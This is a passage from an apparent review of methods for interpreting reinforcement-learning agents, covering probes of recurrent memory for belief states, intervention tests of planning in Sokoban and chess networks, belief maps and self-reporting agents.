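The investigator should compute this score on episodes not used to train the probe, because a probe that combines the activations of hundreds of units may fit its training episodes by chance. A second probe, trained on the raw observations, measures how much can be decoded from the latest input alone. In the robot's case, this probe would give the same output for beliefs of 0.63 and 0.87, since both follow a hum. A third probe is trained on a network of the same design with random weights. Even an untrained network retains some information about its recent inputs, so only the improvement over this third probe's score is due to the agent's training.

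These controls do not show whether the probe has found the robot's own belief or the correct one. Suppose the robot has the reversed odds. After one hum it assigns the charger a probability of 0.90, when the correct figure is 0.63, and after two it assigns 0.97, when the correct figure is 0.87. Its odds in favour of the charger are always about 5.4 times too high. If its memory stores the logarithm of the odds, a probe that predicts log-odds can correct every belief by subtracting a constant, so it would output accurate probabilities even though the robot's own beliefs are wrong.

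An investigator could partly avoid this by training the probe while the camera is working, when the robot can see which room it is in, and then applying the probe to pushes in the dark. Before any sound arrives, the robot's belief about where it has landed is its subjective transition function for a push. A probe that favoured the charger at that point would be evidence of the reversed odds. The test depends on the network storing a location in the same way whether the robot has seen it or inferred it.

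### What value training leaves in the memory

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 showed that belief-like information can appear in small networks that nobody trained to have beliefs. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) borrowed two tasks from experiments on mice. In both, an odour signals a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The liquid always comes in the first task, but in the second it doesn't come on 10% of trials, so a mouse that is still waiting can't be sure it will come.

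The researchers divided time into steps of 200 milliseconds and described the tasks using 25 hidden states, which track the time since the last odour or reward. They trained networks of 50 units to predict future reward from the odours and rewards alone. The networks were value estimators rather than complete agents. They chose no actions because a mouse's actions don't affect what happens in these tasks. A linear probe had these average scores on held-out sessions, across 12 networks per task.

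| | Reward on every trial | Reward missing on 10% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ before training | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| $R^2$ after training | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Although the networks learned from only a single number at each step, they came to carry a lot of information about 25 states. But untrained networks already reached about three-fifths of the trained score, so comparing the two is necessary to see how much training contributed.

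Hennig and colleagues also found that a network with two units could learn to estimate value accurately, although its memory resembled the belief state much less. The probe scored low partly because weighted sums of two numbers can vary in only two directions, while a belief over 25 states can vary in 24. An agent may keep only the information its reward requires, so a robot that gets the same reward in the store and at the charger does not need to remember which one it is in.

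Lambrechts and colleagues tracked this selection during training. They trained agents by Q-learning with five recurrent network architectures and periodically measured the mutual information between memory and belief state. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the robot is equally likely to be in either room and its memory shows which one, the memory carries one bit about its location. They estimated the mutual information with a separate neural network, which gives a lower bound.

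One of their environments was a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and it must remember this until it reaches the junction. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 possible combinations of position and treasure location, so a perfect memory would carry $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

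The total does not show which facts the memory holds. Position accounts for about 5.67 of the 6.67 bits and the treasure for one. An agent that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the clue would still score 5.67 bits, but it would turn the wrong way half the time.

Across environments, agents with more information about the belief state tended to earn more reward.

| Environment | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
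|---|---|---|
| Maze with a corridor of 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Maze with a corridor of 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Corridor of 50, with 30% of moves in a random direction | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Climbing a mountain with only a noisy altimeter | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| The same climb, facing an unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These figures combine networks at different stages of training. Information and return both rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other.

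In a further, more informative experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agents noisy readings of them. As training went on, the agents' memories carried more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. This continued long after the maze agents had learned the best policy. With four drifting variables, however, the memory of one agent design still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

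Finding a variable in an agent's memory is therefore weak evidence that the agent needs it. Failing to find a variable matters more for safety. An overseer who wants to know whether the robot has noticed people in the store may find no trace of them in its memory if people never affected its reward.

### When the probe does the work

Mutual information measures what information a memory contains, regardless of its form. If the robot merely recorded every push and sound, the recording would determine the correct belief state exactly, even though the robot had never weighed one sound against another. A powerful enough probe could apply Bayes' rule to the recording, but then the probe, not the robot, would have computed the belief.

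Restricting the probe to linear combinations reduces this risk but does not remove it. Hennig and colleagues built networks with random connections, scaled so that each input affected the network's activity for a long time, and trained only the final layer, which turned that activity into a value estimate. These networks estimated value almost as well as fully trained ones, and a linear probe could recover beliefs from them too.

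The trained and random networks did differ in how their activity changed over time. The latest possible reward comes 14 steps after an odour, so the correct belief should settle back to "waiting for the next odour" just after that. After a reward, it should settle sooner, in about 10 steps. In every fully trained network, activity took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward. In the random networks that estimated value best, it took around 200 steps after either. This is better evidence than a probe score because it concerns how the network uses its information, not just what a probe can extract.

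Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used a stricter test taken from earlier work on the same kind of agent. They trained one small network to translate the agent's memory into the correct belief state, and another to translate the belief state back into the agent's memory. They then measured each translation's error and how much reward was lost when the translated state replaced the original.

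One of their tasks shows why the direction matters. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a penalty of 100). It can listen for a penalty of 1, and in the easier version it hears the tiger on the correct side 80% of the time. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than about 91% sure that the treasure is behind it. After listening once, the agent can be 80% sure where the treasure is, and after hearing the tiger on the same side twice, it can be 94% sure.

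Now suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left and then on the right. The reports cancel, and the correct belief returns to its starting value of one half. We can easily compute that belief from a memory that records "left, then right", but we can't recover the memory from the belief, because "right, then left" or no reports at all would also give one half.

Kuo and colleagues found that the first translation could work well even for untrained recurrent networks, as one would expect if the translator itself computed the beliefs. They then compared an agent that learned from reward alone with one whose memory was trained only to predict the next observation and reward, and whose separate policy read from that memory. Both came close to the best possible return on most tasks, but the predictive agent's memory was consistently closer to the correct belief state. This difference was most consistent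 in the translation from belief to memory.

The predictive agent also earned more on the hardest tasks. In one, the agent chose among eleven levers. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward indicated which lever gave 5. The agent trained on reward alone learned to pull the eleventh lever first, but did not consistently use this information. Another test used a version of the tiger task in which the tiger sometimes moved. Agents trained with 70% reliable hearing were tested at 80% without retraining. The predictive agents averaged −15.9, compared with −25.6 for the others.

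The two-way test requires more of an agent than having beliefs. An agent that holds the correct belief but also remembers how it got there would fail the second translation. A failure therefore shows that the memory is not a compact belief state, but the agent may still hold the correct belief.

### Where a foraging agent is going

All these tasks are simple enough for investigators to compute or closely approximate the correct belief state. In richer environments, they usually decode facts about the world instead. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive on a 96-by-96 grid, of which they could see only a 9-by-11 window. The agents had to find water and depletable patches of food, avoid predators and sleep. Every episode took place in a new arena. Each agent had a 512-unit recurrent memory and learned by proximal policy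 optimisation, without an explicit world model.

The agents first made widening loops around their starting point, then moved more directly between food patches they had already found. They tended to return to patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more prey, and to avoid patches where they had met predators. Since most patches were out of view at any moment, these choices suggest that the agents remembered something about them. Agents without a recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

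Simmons-Edler and colleagues then trained linear probes on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. The probes could use the agent's memory at a single moment to estimate its position, relative to its starting point, as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, and did so better than a baseline built from how far agents typically move. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this "a strong indicator of planning" in a later account for Harvard's Kempner Institute, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*.

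One reason for caution is that the probes' success depended on an extra training task, in which the agents reported their current position relative to the starting point. When the researchers removed this task, the probes did no better than chance, so training on reward alone had not produced a position code that the probes could find. Agents trained without the task also moved in much the same way, although they did worse in large arenas.

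The second is that a probe can predict the future from information about the present. Suppose the robot always goes from the store to the hall and then to the charger. A probe that decodes "store" from the robot's memory can learn to output "charger" as its location two steps later, even if the robot never predicts where it will go. Foraging agents that keep returning to the same places have similar regularities, and a baseline of typical movement does not control for them. A fairer comparison would train a second probe on the agent's true position and recent path, then test whether the memory adds any predictive information.

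The study also illustrates how much the results depend on what an investigator looks for. The agent's position could be decoded when measured from the starting point, but not when measured relative to the agent's own body. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not record the exact locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes, which limited their ability to test whether agents navigated by landmarks. If an agent represents its location as "just past the second lake", a probe trained to predict coordinates might miss that knowledge.

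### What a partner is about to do

Another agent's goal can also be a hidden state. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small experiment in which two agents cross a 9-by-7 grid through three corridors. Each has a private goal at the end of a corridor, and they lose reward if they collide. Neither is told the other's goal, so each has to infer it by watching the other move.

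Probes trained on one agent's memory predicted which corridor its partner would take. Their F1 score, averaged over the three corridors, combines how many of the predictions for a corridor are right with how many of the actual cases they catch. It rose from 0.344 at the start of an episode, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by the fifth step, so the memory evidently came to carry information about where the partner was heading.

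It is less clear that the agent had inferred an intention. After five steps, the partner's position may reveal its corridor, so a probe could decode the corridor from a memory that records only the position. The post doesn't report a probe trained on the observations alone, which would show how much this explains.

The author raises a different concern, that the decodable intent might be a by-product of shared weights, since both agents ran the same network. If each agent computed its activations only from its own observations, shared weights could not have revealed one agent's goal to the other, and the chance-level score at the start fits this. But with shared weights, an agent might reuse what it had learned for representing its own route to represent its partner's, which would make the result a poor guide to agents trained separately.

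Extending the method to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, proved difficult because the available agents compressed the whole board into 64 numbers, with no part of the memory tied to a particular square. Even in the corridors, adding the probe's direction to an agent's memory barely changed its behaviour, so the agent may not have been using the information in the form the probe found.

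## Testing whether decoded predictions drive an agent's actions

A probe can decode a prediction that the agent never uses. Suppose the robot's memory holds two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Both are 1 when the robot expects its next push to end at the charger and −1 when it expects the push to end at the store. Its policy uses only $x$. A probe trained on $y$ alone would decode the robot's prediction correctly every time, even though nothing the robot does depends on $y$.

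An investigator can find this out by changing each number and watching what the robot does. Suppose its owners want it charged but out of the store, and the robot is about to push because it expects to reach the charger. If setting $x$ to −1 makes it wait instead, the prediction was guiding its choice. Setting $y$ to −1 would not change what the robot does.

In a real network, many activations may carry a prediction together, so investigators shift them along a direction that the probe supplies. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score $w_k \cdot h$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ a list of weights, and outputs the answer with the highest score. The simplest intervention adds the weights to the activations:

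$$h' = h + w_k.$$

This raises the score of answer $k$ by $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$. If the agent uses the information in the form the probe found, it should now act as though it had predicted $k$.

A change in behaviour after an edit is weak evidence that the decoded prediction drives the agent's actions, because a large enough edit to a network can change its behaviour whatever the edit's direction. Investigators therefore also need to test edits of the same size in random directions, tuned as carefully as the real one. If a robot spins on the spot after an edit, that shows only that the edit broke something, so they should count a success only when the agent does the particular thing that the new prediction implies.

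To learn whether the robot looks ahead, an investigator has to change what it expects to happen later and see whether it acts differently now. Other edits could change its actions even if it doesn't look ahead. For example, overwriting the command to its wheels could make it push every time. Overwriting its record of which room it is in could make it act as if it were in a different room, even if its policy were just a table of rooms and actions.

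### An agent that learned to play Sokoban

Several researchers have run such tests on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, and the outcome of every move is deterministic.

Guez and colleagues introduced the network behind these agents, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Most of the later studies use a version with three layers of memory. Each layer is laid out like the board and has 32 channels, each holding one number per square. The network updates each square's numbers based on those of nearby squares, using the same rule everywhere on the board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

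The agent learns from reward without an explicit world model. Guez and colleagues argued from its behaviour that it plans, since it can solve new layouts and solves more levels when given extra computation time before its first move. But a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

### Watching a plan form

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside the agent's network. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using the result to guide the agent's actions. This definition doesn't require an explicit world model.

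They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either answer could be "never." These probes did far better than ones trained on the board itself. A probe that read only the 32 activations at a single square did nearly as well as one that also read the eight squares around it, so the network stores each prediction at the square it concerns.

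The researchers could therefore draw the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. Over successive ticks, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the agent began with a short route that would not work and replaced it with a longer one, or changed which box it would push to which target. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, but the examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

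They also tested the effect of extra thinking time by making the agent stand still for the first five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. With each tick, the arrows predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point that the probes could first decode its plans well. This correlation is weaker evidence, since many abilities improve together during training.

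### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the arrows mattered, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent could walk to the boxes by either route in one set of levels, and push a box to its target by either route in the other. They made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The agent normally took the short route.

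The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. At one square at the start of the long route, they added an arrow pointing along that route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
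| Box's route, probe's directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often for the agent's route, and their success rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Perhaps any large disturbance to the squares on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The clearest result is therefore for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's directions worked 80.6% of the time and random ones hardly ever did.

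In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan changed too. They had drawn only the first arrow of the long route, but a few steps later the probe decoded arrows along the rest of it. A simple command to turn left or right would not explain these later arrows, so the network had evidently built a new plan around the edit.

### Harder levels

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on standard levels chosen for their difficulty. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they made the smallest change that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

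$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \alpha - w \cdot h)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

They also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. The table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often an edit had the intended effect.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
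| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits based on either probe rarely worked. Decoding alone would have given no reason to suspect this.

The best-case figure for boxes counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced this measure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would push a box into an obvious dead end. When they stopped editing, the agent usually made a better plan and followed it instead. They suggest that some edits may fail because they change one square while the activations at other squares still encode the old plan.

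This study also helps explain why thinking time is useful. Giving the agent six extra steps to think at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without those steps, in levels it could solve only with them, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

The agent also gains extra computation time before moving a box by walking in circles. Its decoded plans are worse than usual when it starts circling, and they improve faster while it circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it stand still for the same number of steps instead, it then made the same moves as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The agent can already see the whole board, so it learns nothing new about the level by walking, and the benefit must come from the extra computation.

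### Reading the planner from its weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the same agent's plan without a probe. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as "path channels", in which high activity at a square typically means that a box, or the agent, will leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone does not explain the difference.

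Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing with the earlier probes. The best-case success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's movements and from 82.5% to 86.3% for boxes, though the second difference is within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, much as a probe might use the robot's $y$ as well as its $x$. Edits to channels that hold only the next action succeeded more than 98% of the time, but what those channels hold is more like a command to the robot's wheels than a prediction.

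The network's weights show how it builds the plan. In a channel for pushes to the right, activity at one square spreads to the next square on the right, which is where a pushed box would land. Other weights extend routes backward from the targets or allow routes to turn. Walls produce negative activity, which stops a route and then spreads back along it, erasing the last few steps so that another route can take over. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the negative activity at a wall, and the network planned a route through the wall.

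When two routes compete for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Cutting the weights between the two routes left both active. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared several plans at once, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search. The later evidence suggests a kind of search, but the network does not appear to compare the rewards of complete plans. A shorter route tends to win because it reaches the box first.

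The researchers also used this account to get the agent to solve a larger board. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, so they gave it a simpler output stage that works on boards of any size. Making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong then enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level. They found similar weights in four other networks trained separately.

They describe these weights as part of a learned transition model because they encode how each action changes a position and which moves are impossible. "Part" is accurate because the mechanism mixes the rules of the game with the agent's task. For example, it stops extending a route at a target, although the rules allow the agent to push a box past it.

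### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, had already found signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They studied only its policy network, which chooses a move in a single pass, whereas the full engine searches through possible continuations. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It learned to imitate the results of the engine's search, so look-ahead inside it is weaker evidence about what model-free training can produce.

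Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's choice but barely affected the weaker version's. They then used activation patching, running the network on the original board while replacing its activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

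Unexpectedly, the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the immediate move would land, had an average effect of only 0.55.

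They also found a component that often carried information from the later move's landing square back to the immediate move's landing square. Removing this connection reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the component's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

The results apply only to the kind of puzzle selected. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. Patching shows only that the network depends on the information at a square. Unlike the Sokoban edits, it doesn't replace one expected move with another and check whether the immediate move changes to match.

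Cruz later identified more components of this kind in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that look-ahead can be present without determining the final move. They computed which move each layer would choose if the network stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the full network did not.

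The patching tests gave much the same pattern in these puzzles as in solved ones. Probes could decode the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The look-ahead still raised the probability of the right move, but not enough for the network to choose it. Someone who inferred the network's expectations from its chosen move would wrongly conclude that it had missed the winning line.

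Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the answer, since 87.3% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. They changed the activations near the end of the network to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its moves, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Random directions tuned in the same way helped much less. On a general set of puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, but also to fail 129 that it had previously solved. The change seems to have made the network take more risks in general, as well as letting it play answers it had already found.

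### The charge of circularity

Richens and colleagues object that using such interventions to prove that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. The usual test requires an agent to adapt its behaviour sensibly when someone changes its internal picture of the world. They argue that this amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions, and a related theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that does so under a large enough set of interventions must already have a causal model.

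The best reply is that the experiments measure this consistency instead of assuming it. They could have found none, and some found very little. In the hard Sokoban levels, edits based on the next box worked only 5.5% of the time on average, although the probe decoded that box fairly well. If sensible behaviour under interventions implies a causal model, finding such behaviour is evidence for one.

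The objection still applies when investigators assume consistency to explain a failure. Taufeeque and colleagues used the best-case measure partly because a planning agent would refuse to push a box into a dead end. That is reasonable, but it assumes the agent foresees the dead end. The average of 49.3% does not depend on that assumption. Similarly, an investigator who blames every failed edit on a bad probe could never discover that an agent lacks a model.

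The theorem also requires good performance under many changes to the environment, whereas these experiments make a limited range of changes to activations, so passing them doesn't imply that the agent has a complete causal model. This weakens the charge of circularity, but it also limits what we can conclude from the tests. The Sokoban weights provide separate evidence, because researchers can see in them how a route extends from square to square without first testing how the agent responds to an edit.

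### What a plan leaves out

The Sokoban studies provide strong evidence that an agent can learn to plan without an explicit world model. The agent forms routes in advance, revises them and acts on them. But a plan contains predictions about what the agent intends to do, while a transition function gives the result of every action in every state. If the agent never intends to push a box, its plan may contain nothing about where the box would move.

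The weights that extend routes are closer to a model of the dynamics, since they apply to any route on the board, but they describe a game in which every move has only one possible outcome. An agent playing Sokoban has no reason to learn that an action succeeds 70% of the time, and the tests could not show whether it would get such a probability right. The network's layout also matches the board square for square, which suits a game where each move affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in Mini PacMan and in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

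Researchers could learn more by changing the rules so that a pushed box slides two squares. The weights that Taufeeque and colleagues describe would presumably still extend each route one square at a time, so the agent would plan by the old rules. If it did, its mistakes would be evidence that these weights encode what it expects a push to do.

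## Agents trained to report what they expect

Researchers use probes and edits to try to recover expectations from an agent that has finished training. Someone who controls the training can instead have the agent output its expectations as it learns, or design the task so that the agent needs a readable prediction to succeed. Researchers then know where to find the prediction, but they still have to check whether it guides the agent's actions.

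### Why Q-values can hide the expected outcome

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) aims to explain an agent's action by its intended outcome, meaning the states the agent expects to pass through if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The paper argues that this outcome cannot be recovered afterwards from ordinary Q-values.

In their counterexample, an agent starts at a fork and goes up or down. Each way leads to a junction with two exits, one worth 2 and the other worth 1. Nothing else gives a reward, and there is no discounting. Both junctions are therefore worth 2, so the value of the starting point doesn't show which way the agent expects to go, and the Q-value for going up doesn't even show which junction lies that way.

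According to the paper's abstract, no general method can recover intended outcomes after training, but the theorem covers only environments with more than one optimal policy. Even at the fork, an investigator who knew the layout could simulate each choice by following the agent's highest Q-values. Yau and colleagues object that a simulation shows what the agent will do in the real environment, which may differ from what it learned to expect.

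### Learning a map of future states

Their solution is to learn a second table, the belief map $H$, alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, $H(s,a)$ lists how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits discounted. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent updates both tables:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

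$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in $s'$, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 in the entry for $s$ and $a$ and 0 everywhere else. The map's update is thus the Q-learning update with $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$, which records a visit, in place of the reward.

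Suppose the robot's task ends in whichever room its push leads to, with no discounting. Its map for pushing will settle at about 0.7 visits to the store and 0.3 to the charger. If both rooms are worth 1, the Q-value of a push is 1 whatever the odds, so the odds can be read from the map but not from the Q-value.

Yau and colleagues call a map consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward $R$ and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

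$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a} H(s,a)[\tilde s,\tilde a]\; R(\tilde s,\tilde a).$$

They prove that this holds after every update if both tables start at zero, because multiplying the map's update by the rewards gives the Q-value's update.

Consistency alone doesn't show that a map is right, because when both rooms are worth 1, a map with the reversed odds is also consistent. The better reason to trust the map is that the agent learned it from the same experience as the Q-values, by the same rule. The agent never consults the map, so changing an entry would not change its behaviour.

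### Blackjack, a pole and a taxi

One test compared two blackjack agents, one trained well and one trained poorly on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, the poorly trained agent's map gave too much weight to going bust after taking a card, which explained why it tended to stop drawing early. No single card can take a hand of 7 over 21, so the error was about later draws. Simulating the agent's play with a normal deck would have shown how often it went bust, but not this exaggerated expectation.

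In cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the map and the simulation differed for another reason. Restarting the simulation from the same position always gave the same result, but the map showed the agent's expectations spread over many states. The agent saw only which of 162 coarse bins the cart and pole were in, so it couldn't distinguish starting positions that led to different results.

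A third agent drove a taxi around obstacles to pick up and drop off a passenger. At first its map showed several overlapping routes, which narrowed to one as the trip went on. Subtracting the map for one action from the map for another showed how the agent expected their consequences to differ. In one position, this revealed two routes that Yau and colleagues describe as equally good, although the agent valued them at 7.71 and 7.08. In another, it showed that the agent's second choice would have left the taxi stuck.

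*What Did You Think Would Happen?* also trains neural networks to produce the maps for agents that use deep Q-learning. The consistency proof doesn't apply here because the networks start with random weights. Its supplement describes the taxi comparisons as noticeably fuzzier than those from the tables, though similar.

### How more goals remove the ambiguity

This argument is consistent with the proofs by Richens and colleagues and Letcher and colleagues that investigators can recover the dynamics from a trained agent, because those proofs rely on more information than the value of a single action. At the fork, the agent's Q-values don't distinguish the two junctions because both are worth the same under the only reward. If the agent also had a goal that rewarded only the better exit of the upper junction, its Q-values would distinguish them, since going up would be valuable under that goal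 and going down would be worthless.

In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, an agent's values for a single reward can be enough to recover the dynamics. Letcher and colleagues, whose P-learning method searches for dynamics that fit an agent's values, prove this for rewards that make every state worth a different amount to reach. Almost any randomly chosen reward does this, but the fork's symmetrical rewards do not. When outcomes are random, there generally have to be at least as many goals as states.

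Learning the belief map provides this variety in another way, because it amounts to evaluating the same policy on a separate goal for every state and action. Each entry is the Q-value that the agent's policy would have if the only reward were 1 for taking a particular action in a particular state. If the discount factor is below 1, an accurate and complete map determines the transition function, because only one set of transition probabilities satisfies the Bellman equations for all its entries.

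Richens and Letcher and their colleagues recover the effects of every action, whereas the map shows where the agent expects to go. To work out the agent's expected route from those effects, an investigator also needs the policy, including how the agent chooses between equally good actions.

### Reports that change behaviour

The robot could produce a perfect map without using it. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) tried to prevent this by making an agent depend on its own reports. They trained an extra output to report where objects were, using the true locations as labels, and fed each report back to the agent as input at the next step. Feeding the reports back had little effect on its own, probably because the agent's memory already held the same information.

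They therefore made the agent forget. Its memory normally updates by

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_t),$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the new observation and $z_t$ the last report. During training, they sometimes replaced $m_t$ with $m_0$, the memory from the start of the episode. Apart from the new observation, the report was then the agent's only source of information about what had happened since.

Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to use its reports. In the first, the agent had a 3% chance of losing its memory at each step, and had to keep earning reward after a loss. The other two used recorded experience. One trained the agent to act, after losing its memory, as it would have with its memory intact, and the other trained it to reconstruct the lost memory.

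These agents were tested in a simulated building with five rooms. Each of the four outer rooms contained a duck with a made-up name, such as "dax", and the agent had to touch the duck it was told to find. It could read a duck's name only by entering the room and looking at it. The names had only a 10% chance of being shuffled between trials, so remembering them helped. Some agents reported a location for each of the four names, while others produced a sentence about one of them.

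Roy and colleagues measured two kinds of faithfulness. Correlational faithfulness is how well a report predicts which room the agent visits next. To measure causal faithfulness, they replaced the report with one that placed the requested duck in a random room, then checked whether the agent went there.

An ordinary decoder cannot pass the causal test, because its output doesn't feed into the agent's actions. Feeding the reports back without the forgetting did only slightly better than chance. With reports on all four names, all three forms of forgetting greatly improved causal faithfulness, while correlational faithfulness stayed about the same. Reports in sentences gave weaker results. Training by reward still worked best, imitation worked moderately well, and reconstructing the memory either failed or interfered with learning the task. When the names changed before every trial, inserting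 correct reports could also guide the agents to the right duck.

However, Roy and colleagues reset the agent's memory whenever they changed a report. The agent followed the changed reports after a reset, but it might not do so with its memory intact. They acknowledge that their method needs the reset, and suggest training with more recent memories so that agents learn to combine a report with what they remember.

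The causal test is useful because a robot trained to report where its pushes really lead could learn to report 0.7 for the store while still acting on a belief of 0.3. The ducks experiment covers only beliefs about where objects are, but Roy and colleagues think the method could extend to goals, plans and models of the world.

### Making prediction necessary

*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) makes agents need predictions by hiding most of their observations. Under its method, observational dropout, the agent receives the real observation with probability $p$ at each step. Otherwise it receives the output of an internal model, which generates an observation from the previous one and the agent's last action. The policy cannot distinguish the two. Both the policy and the model learn only from reward, so nothing directly trains the model to be accurate.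 The model's outputs replace observations, so investigators can inspect them in the same form.

The agents learned to swing a pole upright and balance it while seeing only 10% of real observations, and succeeded about half the time with 5%. To test the agents' internal models, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside them and tried these policies in the real task. The best models came from agents that had seen few real observations, and policies trained in them could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. In one model, the pole balanced at a tilt. Agents that saw more real observations didn't need a model and didn't learn one.

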